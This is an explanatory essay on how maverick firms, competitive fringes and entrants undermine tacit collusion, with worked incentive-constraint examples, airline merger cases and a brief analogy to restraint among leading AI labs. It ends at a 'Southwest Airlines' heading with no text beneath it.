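# Maverick Firms and Competitive Fringes: How Outsiders Destabilize Coordination

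## Coordination among rivals and the firms that stay outside it

Coordination means that rivals all hold back from competing, even though any one of them would gain by breaking from the others. In the usual example, a few sellers keep their prices high, either by open agreement or because each expects the others to do the same, and all of them earn more than they would by competing. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, treats this as a harm to buyers. Coordination is fragile because some firms have less reason than their rivals to go along with it and others never took part. Either a reluctant firm, which antitrust lawyers call a maverick, or the small suppliers outside the group, which economists call a competitive fringe, can pull down a price that the group wants to keep up.

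### Why rivals hold back, and why each has a reason to cheat

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $6 a unit, and buyers will take 100 units a week at any price up to $10. If the firms compete, each can win every buyer by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls towards $6, where neither makes a profit. If both charge $10 and split the sales, each makes $4 a unit on 50 units, or $200 a week.

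If one firm charges $9.90 while its rival charges $10, it wins all the buyers and earns a profit of $390, nearly double what it would earn at $10. The rival has the same incentive. If the firms competed for only one week, both would undercut the $10 price.

But the firms compete again the following week. A firm that has lost its customers can cut its own price, and if the price then stays at $6, the cheat has gained $190 once and loses $200 every week after that. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, bases its analysis on this trade-off. Retaliation can simply be a return to ordinary competition, though the report also describes harsher kinds: a temporary price war that takes profits below the competitive level, or measures aimed at the cheat alone. Retaliation has to cost the cheat more than it gained by cheating,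 and the other firms must want to carry it out when the time comes. A price war costs them money too, and the threat of one won't deter a firm that expects them to back down.

The threat deters a firm more if the firm cares more about later profits. Economists measure this with the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value to a firm today of one dollar of profit next period. At a weekly discount factor of 0.9, next week's $200 is worth $180 today, the following week's $162, and all future weeks together $1,800. No sensible firm gives that up to gain $190 by cheating now. At 0.3, all future weeks together are worth about $86, and the firm cheats. For two identical firms the threshold is one half, which follows from the general condition on each firm's incentives. If a firm faces no risk and can borrow freely, its discount factor reflects only the interest rate. A firm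 that doubts it will survive the year has a lower one.

Speed matters for the same reason. If the rival takes a month to notice the $9.90 price, the cheating firm collects the extra $190 four times before the rival responds. Secret discounts therefore threaten coordination more than published ones. Large, rare orders also threaten it, because the gain from a single order may exceed the loss from any later punishment. *Lessening of Competition Through Coordinated Interaction*, a section of the US merger guidelines that the agencies have since replaced, treats quick detection and punishment as central to coordination and predicts that coordination will fail where both are likely to be slow.

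Not every competition authority accepts that test. The International Competition Network (2025), an association of competition agencies, reports in its recommended practices on mergers that some of its members do not ask whether firms can detect and deter cheating. These members reason that tacit coordination can occur even when firms cannot do so, since firms may just follow the market leader's price. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof, because an agency that must prove there is a working system of punishment before it can block a merger will block fewer mergers.

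Firms can reach this position in two ways. They can form a cartel, explicitly agreeing on prices, quantities or market shares. Or they can collude tacitly, with no agreement, because they expect retaliation if they break ranks. Tacit collusion may involve no communication. Each of the two firms sees the other charging $10, guesses what would follow a cut, and leaves its own price alone. "Collusion" is a slightly misleading word for this, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that "tacit coordination" would suit lawyers better. They keep "tacit collusion" because it is the usual term among economists, who mean only that the outcome can look just like a cartel's. The distinction matters more in law, because the US ban on anticompetitive agreements often cannot reach firms that never agreed on anything. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 3*, part of the 2023 US merger guidelines, gives this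 as the reason the agencies focus on stopping mergers that would make tacit coordination easier.

The example shows only that coordination can last. Two patient firms may hold the price at $10, or they may compete every week as if it were the last, and the theory allows both outcomes. Ivaldi and colleagues likewise note that theory identifies the outcomes firms could sustain but does not predict which one a given industry will settle on. Theory is good at showing which changes make coordination harder, and one of these is the arrival or presence of a firm with different incentives.

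### Mavericks, fringe suppliers and entrants

Coordination seldom covers a whole market. It can leave out some sellers, products or customers, or stop well short of the monopoly price, and still make buyers pay more than they would under competition. An outsider is any firm that the coordination does not bind. Outsiders are in quite different positions, and the clearest way to distinguish them is by how the threat of retaliation affects each.

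A maverick is already in the market and could join the coordination. It weighs the same gains and losses as the other firms, but its incentives make it the least willing to go along, which limits what the whole group can sustain. If one firm in the example sells only 20 of the 100 units, coordination earns it $80 a week. With enough capacity to serve every customer, it could earn $390 at once by undercutting, and it would then have only $80 a week to lose. Its large rival earns $320 a week from the high price, so it has a much stronger reason to keep coordinating. *Guideline 3* likewise says that small firms may have less incentive to coordinate because they have more to gain from winning new business. Size is only one possible source of the difference in incentives, and a small firm with no spare capacity is not a maverick.

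*Coordinated Effects in Merger Review* (Loertscher and Marx, 2021) notes that the term "maverick" is widely used but rarely rigorously defined, as the official definitions show. The Department of Justice describes a maverick as a firm with "a disruptive presence in a market", which identifies an effect but not its cause. The older American guidelines defined it as a firm with a greater economic incentive to deviate from coordination than most of its rivals. The older definition is more useful because an investigator can assess what a firm stands to gain by cheating before it has disrupted anything. It also guards against mistaking a conspicuous competitor for an important one. A firm may cut prices this year because of a passing glut and have no lasting reason to do so, which is why Ivaldi and colleagues want to know the source of unusual behaviour before anyone builds a case on it.

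A maverick does not have to defy the group openly. Baker (2002), in *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, describes it as the firm that constrains prices when coordination in an industry is incomplete. Such a firm might join its rivals in a modest price rise but stay out of a large one. The others then have to settle for the modest rise or none, and buyers benefit even though the maverick never starts a price war.

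The competitive fringe consists of suppliers outside the coordinating group who take the market price as given and sell as much as is profitable at that price. Each is too small to move the price, so none has a reason to hold back output to support it, and none expects a rival to single it out for punishment. If a few small workshops with costs of $7 to $10 a unit join the market of the two equal firms described earlier, they produce nothing at a price of $6. At $10 they might make 20 units between them, leaving the two large firms to share the remaining 80 (the residual demand) and earn $160 each instead of $200. The workshops make these sales with little or no undercutting, because the large firms keep the price up by limiting their own output. The higher the group sets the price, the more workshops find it profitable to produce.

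In that example the fringe makes coordination less profitable but does not end it, since $160 is still much better than nothing. The International Competition Network warns agencies that a fringe of small firms may not make coordination any less likely if the larger firms can sustain it among themselves, or if the small ones cannot expand. Had the workshops been able to supply 90 units, the two large firms would have been left with $20 a week each, and holding back output would hardly have been worthwhile. The effect of a fringe therefore depends on how much output it can add as the price rises, while the effect of a maverick may depend on whether that one firm is willing to coordinate.

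An entrant arrives later, attracted by high prices. Patents, the cost of a plant, and other barriers can make entry slow or expensive. Once in the market, an entrant joins the fringe if it is small and sells what it can at the going price. It is a maverick if it is big enough that the group needs its cooperation to succeed, but less willing than the others to cooperate. It may also come to terms with the incumbents and stop being an outsider.

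Unlike the other two, entrants can undermine coordination before they enter the market. If both firms in the example expect a newcomer to drive the price down to $6 in a month, each has only a few weeks of high profits left to protect. In the last of those weeks, a firm has no future high profits to lose by undercutting, and because both firms expect this, they have little more reason to hold back the week before. Ivaldi and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating entry as a probability. The more likely entry is, the less a firm fears retaliation, because its future profits may disappear whatever it does, so coordination is nearly impossible when entry is almost certain.

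These authorities disagree about how much outsiders achieve in practice. Ivaldi and colleagues hold that firms cannot sustain collusion at all without barriers to entry, and that a true maverick makes it "difficult if not impossible". The International Competition Network thinks disruptive forces of any kind rarely prevent coordination in a concentrated market that is prone to it. The first view comes from models in which the entrant always has the capacity to compete and the maverick never changes its strategy. The second is a working judgement offered to enforcers, who have learned to discount the claim, made by almost every merging company, that some small rival will keep it competitive. Neither view rests on a measurement of how often outsiders succeed, which can come only from the record of actual cartels.

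### Coordination on things other than price

The logic of the example also applies when rivals coordinate on something other than price. They can limit output, or divide up territories or customers to avoid competing with each other. They can also agree, or come to expect, that nobody will add a certain feature to a product. In each case, they all do better if they all hold back, but each does better still if it is the only one that doesn't.

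How easily firms can retaliate depends on what they are coordinating on. Firms that build fewer plants now can expect higher prices later, which gives them a reason to coordinate on capacity. But a plant may last thirty years, and if one firm breaks ranks and builds, its rivals cannot undo the expansion by punishing it. Ivaldi and colleagues report an analysis in which firms have no scope to coordinate on capacity when demand is constant and plants never wear out. Growing demand creates some scope, because rivals can retaliate in later rounds of building.

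Coordinating on research is harder still. Ivaldi and colleagues called collusion on research and development "very unlikely" because rivals cannot easily see how much effort a laboratory puts in, results are uncertain, and years may pass before a breach shows. More than twenty years later, the International Competition Network says firms can coordinate to delay launches and reduce innovation, even in innovative markets if barriers to entry are high. The two views are partly compatible. Rivals can see a launch but not the research effort inside a firm, so an understanding to delay launches is easier to police than one to limit research.

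Firms can coordinate on caution too. Two makers of a new machine might each test it for an extra year, though both know that whichever skipped the extra tests would win the early customers. To an economist, this is the same situation as the $10 price, including the temptation to cheat. Whether it is good for an outsider to disrupt the coordination depends on what the firms were coordinating on. Breaking up a price cartel helps buyers, but breaking up joint caution may harm third parties who neither make nor buy the product.

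Joint caution of this sort could matter a great deal in artificial intelligence (AI). The leading labs are the developers with the most capable models, which in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Restraint is a developer's choice to delay, limit or forgo training or releasing a model for the sake of safety. A lab can practise restraint alone, but it becomes coordination when several labs hold back together although each would gain by going ahead. Some developers outside this group sell access to their models cheaply. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot recall a published model once others have copies. Whether these outside developers would affect the labs' restraint as mavericks, as a fringe or as entrants depends on whether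 they could have joined it, how far behind they are, and whether anything the leading labs might do in return would hurt them enough to matter.

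## How one firm's incentives limit what a group can sustain

The trade-off between cheating now and losing later profits can be stated as an exact condition using three levels of a firm's profit per period. C is its profit while everyone cooperates. D is its profit in the period when it cheats and its rivals have not yet reacted. N is its profit in every later period, once the rivals have returned to ordinary competition. D exceeds C, which makes cheating tempting, and C exceeds N, which makes the return to competition a punishment.

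### The incentive constraint

Write δ for the discount factor. A profit of C in every period, starting now, is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats now earns D once and N in every period after that, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). It cooperates if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and collecting the terms in δ gives

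δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

This is the firm's incentive constraint, and the fraction on the right is its threshold. The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus C − N, the loss in each later period. When the gain and the per-period loss are equal, the threshold is one half, as it was for the two firms selling at $10.

Ivaldi and colleagues apply the condition to any number of identical firms that can each capture the whole market by slightly undercutting the others and that earn nothing in a price war. With n firms, each gets 1/n of the joint profit, so the threshold discount factor is 1 − 1/n, or two thirds for three firms and 0.9 for ten. If shares differ, a firm with share s needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, so the smallest firm has the highest threshold.

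Market shares are only a rough guide, though, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out. Firms with the same costs and product would have no particular reason to have different shares. If one firm is much smaller than the others, it probably has higher costs, a different product or less capacity, and any of these will also change what it could earn by cheating.

The group can keep the price up only if the condition holds for every member, so the firm with the highest threshold is the candidate for maverick.

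### Three firms sharing a profit of 100

Suppose three firms could earn a joint profit of 100 per period by cooperating. Any of them could earn 90 by cheating for one period, and each would earn 10 per period under punishment. They divide the joint profit 45, 40 and 15. The largest firm's threshold is (90 − 45)/(90 − 10), or 0.56. The middle firm's is 0.63 and the smallest firm's is 0.94.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the two larger firms would cooperate, but the smallest would cheat even though it knows exactly what will follow. Cooperation is worth 15/0.1, or 150, to the smallest firm, while cheating is worth 180, made up of 90 at once and 90 in discounted later profits.

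If the firms divide the profit 40, 35 and 25 instead, cooperation is worth 250 to the smallest firm and its threshold falls to 0.81. The other two firms' thresholds rise a little because they have given up some profit, but both stay well below 0.9, so all three firms now cooperate.

| Case | Largest firm | Middle firm | Smallest firm | Outcome at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 45, 40 and 15 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.94 | Smallest firm cheats |
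| Shares of 40, 35 and 25 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.81 | All cooperate |
| Shares of 45, 40 and 15, smallest firm short of capacity | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 | All cooperate |

The original arrangement failed because of how the profit was divided. At a discount factor of 0.9, the condition C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN means that each firm needs a profit of at least 18 per period. The three firms needed 54 in total and had 100 to share, but the smallest firm's share was 3 too low. Firms that can negotiate might fix this quickly, but firms that collude tacitly have no meeting at which to do it, and their shares depend on which customers happen to buy from which firm. Below a discount factor of about 0.71, even negotiation would not help, because no division of 100 would satisfy all three.

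Suppose the shares are again 45, 40 and 15, but the smallest firm has little spare capacity. If it cut its price, it could serve only a few more customers, so cheating would earn it 30 instead of 90. Its threshold is then (30 − 15)/(30 − 10), or 0.75, so at a discount factor of 0.9 it cooperates and is not a maverick, despite its small share.

At 0.9, the firm with little capacity still has the highest threshold of the three, but the price would not change if that firm became somewhat more or less willing to cooperate. Having the tightest constraint is therefore not enough to make a firm a maverick. The constraint must also bind, meaning that the group would do something different if that firm's incentives changed.

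### Baker's theory of the price-constraining firm

In the simplest model, the threshold discount factor for coordination is the same at every price, so a group that can sustain a small price rise can also sustain the monopoly price. Ivaldi and colleagues describe this as a peculiarity of the model. More generally, for a range of discount factors, firms can sustain some increase over the competitive price but not the largest one.

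Suppose the three firms' products differ slightly, so that buyers are slow to switch after a modest price rise. With a modest rise, the smallest firm earns 13 per period by cooperating and could earn 35 by cheating. Its threshold is (35 − 13)/(35 − 10), or 0.88, so it cooperates at a discount factor of 0.9. With the full rise, its threshold is 0.94, so it cheats.

The smallest firm thus limits the group to the modest rise, which is the incomplete coordination that Baker describes. The theory implies that, within some range, the price depends only on the maverick's incentives. If the largest firm became more patient, the price would not change, because that firm was already willing to raise it further.

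This matters most when firms merge. With the original shares of 45, 40 and 15, and D and N unchanged for simplicity, a merger between the largest and middle firms creates a firm that earns 85 by cooperating and has almost no reason to cheat. But the smallest firm's threshold is still 0.94, so the arrangement still fails at 0.9. If the largest firm buys the smallest one instead, two firms again remain, but the highest threshold is now the middle firm's 0.63, so the high price becomes sustainable. Bromfield and Olczak (2018), in *The Role of the Maverick Firm Concept in European Commission Merger Decisions*, draw attention to this distinction in Baker's work, where a maverick that stays outside a merger may continue to constrain the price and prevent the merger from doing harm.

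Often nobody can tell which firm is the maverick, or how a merger would change its incentives. For those cases, Baker keeps a role for the older presumption that mergers in concentrated markets are harmful. A merger is more likely to involve the maverick when there are fewer firms, which supports this presumption. If each of n firms is equally likely to be the maverick, a merger between two of them involves it with probability 2/n, which is 2/3 with three firms and 1/5 with ten.

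### Three ways to find the maverick

*Endogenous Maverick Behavior* (Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel, 2020) reviews three kinds of evidence that Baker proposes for identifying a maverick. The most direct is observing which firm starts price cuts or refuses to follow when others raise prices. This requires no theory of the firm's motives, but it does require some failed attempts to raise prices. If rivals know how far the maverick will follow and never try to go further, the firms' conduct will not reveal the constraint.

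Baker's second method looks at how the market responds to shocks, which are outside events that change the costs or demand of particular firms. A shock to the maverick should move the market price much more than a similar shock to another firm. If the largest of the three firms suffers a strike, its threshold may rise from 0.56 to 0.65 with no effect on what the group can sustain. A much smaller change in the smallest firm's position could determine whether the group can raise the price. This method tests the theory's central claim, but an investigator has to find a shock that affected mainly one firm.

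The remaining method is to look for features that would make a firm reluctant to coordinate, such as unusually low costs, spare capacity, a way to expand sales in secret, or less concern for future profits. Each of these affects the incentive constraint. Spare capacity raises D, as the example showed. Low costs raise N, because an efficient firm can still make money in a price war. If the middle firm earned 30 per period under punishment instead of 10, its threshold would rise from 0.63 to 0.83. A firm that cares less about future profits has a lower discount factor, which makes any threshold harder to meet.

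Secrecy matters because it delays the rivals' response. A firm that can cheat for two periods before its rivals notice earns D twice, so the condition becomes δ² ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). The new threshold for δ is the square root of the old one, which raises the middle firm's threshold from 0.63 to 0.79.

These features alone are weak evidence that a firm is a maverick. Kwoka and colleagues object that every industry has a firm with the lowest costs, and many industries have spare capacity at times, yet not every industry has a recognized maverick. Some firms with all of these features cooperate anyway. An investigator therefore needs to estimate how large a feature is and whether it makes the firm's constraint bind.

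### Northwest and the airline fare rises

Baker's extended example is the US passenger airline industry, where carriers could see one another's fares. Northwest's rivals repeatedly tried to raise fares across their whole systems, but withdrew the increases when Northwest refused to go along. The American Antitrust Institute's *Review of Proposed Alliance of Delta, Northwest, and Continental Airlines* (2002), a letter to federal authorities that Baker signed with Albert Foer and the economist Alfred Kahn, summarizes this pattern and cites Baker's article for it.

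When Northwest did not raise its own fares, the other airlines had to either lose passengers or give up the increase. The fares that remained could still have been above the competitive level, because an increase that Northwest was willing to match would have gone through. The repeated retreats therefore show a limit on how far the airlines could coordinate, but do not rule out coordination within that limit.

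The letter asked whether a ten-year alliance with Delta and Continental would change this. The three airlines planned to sell seats on one another's flights, coordinate their schedules and share their frequent-flyer programmes. An allied airline has to give some weight to its partners' interests. In terms of the incentive constraint, some of the passengers Northwest won by keeping its fares down would come from its own allies, so holding out would be worth less to it. The letter asked the government to find out whether Northwest still deserved its reputation and, if it did, whether the alliance would weaken its incentive to resist. It did not predict that Northwest would stop holding out.

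The airline example also shows that the incentive constraint does not cover everything a maverick may do. The constraint describes a firm that is already part of an understanding and is considering breaking it, but Northwest stopped an understanding from forming at a higher fare. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, makes a similar criticism of models of repeated competition in general. These models can test whether firms would keep to a common understanding, but they assume the understanding exists and explain little about how firms reach one. If one firm expects the price to be $100 and another expects $101, the second may read the first firm's price as cheating and begin a price war, even though both wanted to cooperate.

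Farrell also notes that in these models firms could often collude even in very unconcentrated markets. For example, if firms change prices weekly and borrow at about 10 percent a year, their weekly discount factor is roughly 0.998. The formula 1 − 1/n then implies that five hundred identical firms could sustain the monopoly price, which nobody expects to happen. Slow detection and doubts about survival would lower the effective discount factor, but Farrell suspects that reaching an understanding is usually harder than sustaining it.

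A discount factor of 0.998 makes the incentive constraint less useful as a forecast, because even the smallest firm in the example, with a threshold of 0.94, would cooperate. The constraint is more useful for comparing firms. A firm that gains little from a high price has little reason to refrain from cheating or to follow a rival's price rise. Northwest undermined coordination by not following such rises.

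### When coordination stops paying for the others

Loertscher and Marx define a maverick as a firm whose presence makes coordination unprofitable for the other firms, which would profit from it if the maverick were absent. They ask whether each firm in a subset of the market would gain by joining a scheme that divides the business among them. As Kwoka and colleagues explain the approach, suppliers bid for a buyer's procurement contracts, and each coordinating supplier has some probability of being chosen as the group's only bidder.

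For example, suppose a buyer holds an auction for one machine and will pay up to $100. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100, and only the supplier knows it. The supplier with the lowest cost wins and is paid the second-lowest cost, or $100 if nobody else is bidding. Across contracts won and lost, a supplier's average profit per contract is $50 with no rivals, $16.67 with one, $8.33 with two, and $5 with three.

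Suppose two suppliers toss a coin to decide which of them will bid. If no one else is in the market, each can expect half of $50, or $25, instead of the $16.67 it would earn by competing.

Then a more efficient supplier enters, whose cost is the lower of two ordinary draws. For the two original suppliers, competing against it is like competing against two ordinary rivals. If everyone competes, the original suppliers earn $5 each. If they toss a coin to decide which of them bids, the one that bids can expect $8.33, so each expects about $4.17 before the toss. They are better off competing because the efficient supplier takes many of the contracts that the absent bidder might have won and gets much of the benefit of their restraint.

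The newcomer is a maverick by Loertscher and Marx's definition. If the entrant had only ordinary efficiency, the original two firms would get $8.33 each whether they competed or tossed a coin.

The auction has no discount factor, and the scheme would lose the two suppliers money even if they trusted each other completely. The definition therefore differs from the incentive constraint, under which cooperation may be profitable for everyone and still fail because someone would gain by cheating. In Baker's account, the maverick holds the price down while coordination continues, whereas here its presence determines whether the others coordinate at all.

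Loertscher and Marx find that the risk of schemes for choosing a bidder depends on how much outside competition the coordinating firms face, how strong and how similar they are, how much power the buyer has, and whether firms own their suppliers or customers. Their definition is exact but harder to use outside that setting. For example, an airline that refuses a fare rise has no obvious equivalent in a bidder-selection scheme. Kwoka and colleagues doubt that investigators could easily estimate the probabilities the definition requires, or apply the test to the standard models of firms that set prices or quantities.

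### Does the label add anything?

Every group has a firm with the tightest constraint, unless several tie for it, so calling a firm a maverick may only label the one with that constraint. Fruits (2020) takes this objection further in *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness*, arguing that if all firms have the same costs and face the same demand, each has the same incentive to undercut, and "if everyone's a maverick, then no one's a maverick." If the theorist makes one firm different, Fruits argues, the result merely repeats that assumption.

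Fruits was responding to an experiment by Donja Darai, Catherine Roux and Frédéric Schneider. In each session, four people played firms with no production costs, and a computer bought 300 units from whoever asked the lowest price. Between rounds, the players could offer to merge. Those who had set the lowest prices received more offers and were more reluctant to accept them, which the experimenters took as evidence that mergers can eliminate mavericks. Fruits proposes two other explanations. A player who kept winning might have seen no reason to share profits with the losers, and a player who kept bidding low might not have understood that merging into a monopoly was the quickest way to make money. About 80 percent of the sessions ended in monopoly, so most of the supposed mavericks eventually merged.

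The criticism of the experiment is strong because all four players had identical costs and capacity, so a low bid could not reveal a difference in economic incentives. The criticism also shows why conduct alone is poor evidence that a firm is a maverick.

But having the highest threshold does not by itself make a firm the binding constraint. In the three-firm example, the smallest firm always had the highest threshold but was a maverick in only one of the three cases. Calling a firm a maverick is a claim about what would happen if it changed or disappeared, and that claim can be false. A market may also have no maverick under Loertscher and Marx's definition. A firm does not qualify if the others would profit from coordinating whether or not it was present, or if coordination would still be unprofitable after it left.

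Differences between firms can be measured rather than assumed, as Turner (2024) did in *Coordinated Effects in the American Airlines-US Airways Merger*. Before the two airlines merged in 2013, US Airways depended much more than the other long-established carriers (American, Delta and United) on passengers who changed planes at its hubs. Turner estimated how easily these carriers could have sustained collusion and found that US Airways was the least inclined to take part, and that the merger made collusion easier to sustain. When Turner simulated the same merger without the unusual features of US Airways' network, the incentive to collude hardly changed, even though the merger still left one fewer airline.

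That comparison rebuts most of the complaint, because both simulated mergers should have had similar effects if only the number of firms mattered. The result depends on Turner's model of demand and of how airlines would punish a defector. It also concerns only the incentive to collude, so it cannot prove that the airlines colluded.

Fares moved in the direction the theory predicts. Turner found that between 2014 and 2016, the fares of the long-established carriers rose by about 3 percent relative to those of other airlines. Delta's rose by about 7 percent and United's by about 3 percent, while those of the merged American hardly changed. In *Examining the Coordinated Effects of the AA/USAir Merger*, Kim and Park (2021) found that on routes where US Airways had been dominant, airlines outside the merger substantially raised their prices for connecting flights. The increases followed the end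 of Advantage Fares, the programme through which US Airways had sold connecting flights at a discount. Rivals would be expected to raise prices when a constraint on the whole group disappears. A change in demand or ordinary market power could also explain the increases, although Kim and Park rule out several of the alternatives.

Calling one firm a maverick is least informative when firms are nearly alike. If three firms have thresholds of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, removing the first makes almost no difference, because the second then limits the group at nearly the same discount factor. In the worked example, the two highest thresholds were 0.94 and 0.63, so removing one firm allowed the group to sustain coordination at discount factors between them. A firm's importance as a maverick depends on this gap, which an investigator can estimate only by examining the second most reluctant firm as carefully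 as the first.

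## Why a firm undercuts its rivals, and when it stops

Low production costs, spare capacity and trouble with creditors all come and go, and even the firm most reluctant to coordinate may stop undercutting its rivals once its reason for doing so disappears. Kwoka and colleagues therefore treat maverick conduct as a strategy that a firm follows only while it is profitable. How well that description fits depends on the cause of the undercutting, since some causes last much longer than others.

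### Lower costs and spare capacity

In the earlier example, two firms share 100 buyers at $10. If one still has costs of $6 a unit but the other has cut its costs to $4, the low-cost firm earns $300 a week from half the sales. It could earn almost $600 by undercutting slightly. In the price war that followed, it could charge just under $6, keep every customer and earn about $200 a week, because its rival could not match that price without losing money. Its threshold discount factor is (600 − 300)/(600 − 200), or 0.75, compared with 0.5 for two firms with equal costs. If its costs fell to $2, it would earn $400 a week whether it fought a price war or shared the buyers at $10, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it from undercutting.

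The high-cost firm can make coordination easier to sustain by giving up some sales. If the low-cost firm, whose costs are $4, sells 60 of the 100 units, both firms have a threshold of 0.6. Any further concession would make the high-cost firm the more reluctant of the two, so they can never get back to a threshold of 0.5. They may also disagree about the price. If buyers purchase less as the price rises, the low-cost firm wants a lower price than its rival does, because it loses a bigger margin on each sale lost to a higher price.

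The firm with the most spare capacity may be the largest in the market. Suppose one firm can make 90 units a week and the other 30, and they split the 100 buyers 75 to 25. If the large firm cheats, it gains 15 sales for a week. The small firm can retaliate by selling all 30 of its units at a low price, but the other 70 buyers can then buy only from the large firm, which can charge them $10. The large firm therefore loses the profit on only five units a week, and its threshold is 15/20, or 0.75.

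In *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2008) compared laboratory markets in which two or three sellers had equal or unequal capacities. For a given number of sellers, prices were lower when capacities were unequal, even though those markets were more concentrated. A merger that left fewer firms but made them unequal raised prices, but not by a statistically significant amount.

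### Short horizons and the need for customers

A firm in financial trouble has a low discount factor, since it needs cash now and may not survive to face retaliation. Busse (2002), in *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars*, tested this on 14 major airlines between 1985 and 1992 and found that those in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars, particularly if heavily in debt. Weak airlines may also have had more empty seats to fill, another reason to cut fares.

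Impatience alone does not make coordination impossible, because patient rivals can accept smaller shares of the profit and leave more for the impatient firm. Suppose three firms with equal costs share a market, and two of them have a discount factor of 0.9. Each of the two will cooperate for 10 percent of the profit, which leaves up to 80 percent for the third. That is enough for the third firm to cooperate unless its discount factor is below 0.2. If the two patient firms instead have a discount factor of 0.7, they need 30 percent each, which leaves at most 40 percent for the third, and coordination fails if its discount factor is below 0.6. Distress is also temporary, since the firm either recovers or goes out of business.

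Other firms undercut because of how they do business. Engel and Ockenfels, in *Maverick* (2020), mention firms that reward their managers for sales volume, and newcomers whose potential customers would find it costly to change supplier. These newcomers must offer large discounts to attract customers. Once they have them, the same switching cost discourages those customers from leaving, so the newcomers have less reason to keep prices low.

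"A different business model" can be an empty explanation, though. In a 1989 article, Kwoka modelled a market in which one firm had a different expectation of how rivals would respond to its output, and showed that a merger removing this firm could make the whole market more cooperative. Kwoka and colleagues object that the article never explained why a firm would adopt such a strategy. Field evidence often has the same gap. Engel and Ockenfels cite research by Andrew Eckert and Douglas West on petrol prices in Ottawa and Vancouver, where conditions for tacit collusion were similar but prices in Ottawa were much more volatile. Eckert and West traced the difference to a maverick in Ottawa, but this finding doesn't explain the firm's motive.

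### A model of a maverick that grows up

Kwoka and colleagues built a model to fill this gap. One incumbent and one entrant make the same product, and buyers purchase 1 − p units at price p. The entrant has no production costs but can make at most K units. The incumbent produces at a cost of c per unit and can serve every buyer.

If the entrant acts independently, it sells all K units and the incumbent serves the residual demand, 1 − K − p. The incumbent's profit is (p − c)(1 − K − p), which is highest at a price of (1 − K + c)/2. The entrant charges the same price, since it has nothing more to sell and would gain nothing by going lower. Its profit is

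K(1 − K + c)/2.

If the two firms cooperate, they raise the price to (1 + c)/2, where total sales are (1 − c)/2. The entrant still sells K units, and the incumbent cuts its output to make room. They pool their profits, which come to (1 − c)²/4 + cK, and divide the pool in proportion to output. The entrant's share of output is 2K/(1 − c), so it receives

K(1 − c)/2 + 2cK²/(1 − c).

Setting the first profit above the second and simplifying gives the condition for the entrant to act as a maverick:

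K < 2c(1 − c)/(3c + 1).

With c at 0.2, the entrant switches to cooperation at a capacity of 0.20. The table gives each firm's profit at four capacities.

| Entrant's capacity | Price if independent | Entrant's profit, independent | Entrant's profit, cooperating | Incumbent's profit, entrant independent | Incumbent's profit, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.135 |
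| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.119 | 0.131 | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.055 |

A small entrant hardly affects the price, so it can sell all its output at a good margin while the incumbent limits production. As the entrant grows, its output lowers the price on every unit it sells, so cooperating becomes more attractive. When it switches to cooperating at a size of 0.20, the price rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and total output falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

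The same switch can happen without any growth. If the entrant's capacity stays at 0.20 and the incumbent's cost falls from 0.4, the entrant gives up its independence when that cost reaches 0.2. With a cost of 0.1, the critical capacity is only about 0.14, and with no cost difference at all the entrant would cooperate at any size. (Once the cost difference exceeds one third, widening it further lowers the critical capacity instead.)

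Kwoka and colleagues also allow for several incumbents that compete with one another in quantities unless the entrant cooperates. With n incumbents, the critical capacity is

(1 − c)(n(3c − 1) + c + 1) / (2(2nc + c + 1)).

For two incumbents and a cost of 0.2, the critical capacity is 0.08. Competition between the incumbents lowers the price that an independent entrant can charge, so independence is worth less. With three incumbents, the critical capacity falls to zero. These results depend on the incumbents competing whenever the entrant stays out. If they could coordinate perfectly without the entrant, it would in effect face a single incumbent and would remain a maverick up to a capacity of 0.20.

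### How much rests on the division of profit

The entrant sells the same K units whether or not it cooperates. If it kept the revenue from its own sales, it would earn K(1 + c)/2 by cooperating. That is more than it earns independently at every capacity, so it would never be a maverick. In the model, a small entrant refuses to cooperate because the firms pool their profits and divide them in proportion to output, which makes it share the benefit of its low costs with the incumbent.

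At a capacity of 0.20, for example, the entrant takes in 0.12 at the cooperative price but has to pay 0.02 of that to the incumbent, which leaves it with 0.10. Without that payment the incumbent would earn 0.08, less than the 0.09 it gets when the entrant is independent, and would have no reason to cut its output. Only a cartel could easily arrange such a transfer, so the exact thresholds are of little use for understanding tacit collusion. More generally, a growing firm suffers more from the low prices its own output causes, and this does not depend on the transfer.

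Cooperation also stops suiting the incumbent once the entrant grows large enough, at a capacity of about 0.27 when c is 0.2. Beyond that, as Kwoka and colleagues acknowledge, the entrant would have to make an extra payment to the incumbent to compensate for its shrinking output. An entrant with a capacity of 0.20 already makes 40 percent of all sales before it switches, which is a large share for a firm described as small in the model.

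The model is also static. It has no discount factor or retaliation, and the entrant's capacity grows for reasons outside the model. A forward-looking firm might add capacity faster to bargain for a larger share later, or stay small to avoid provoking the incumbent. Kwoka and colleagues list the static setting and the division of profit among the model's limitations, and present the model as a demonstration that economists can explain maverick conduct instead of assuming it.

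### Southwest Airlines

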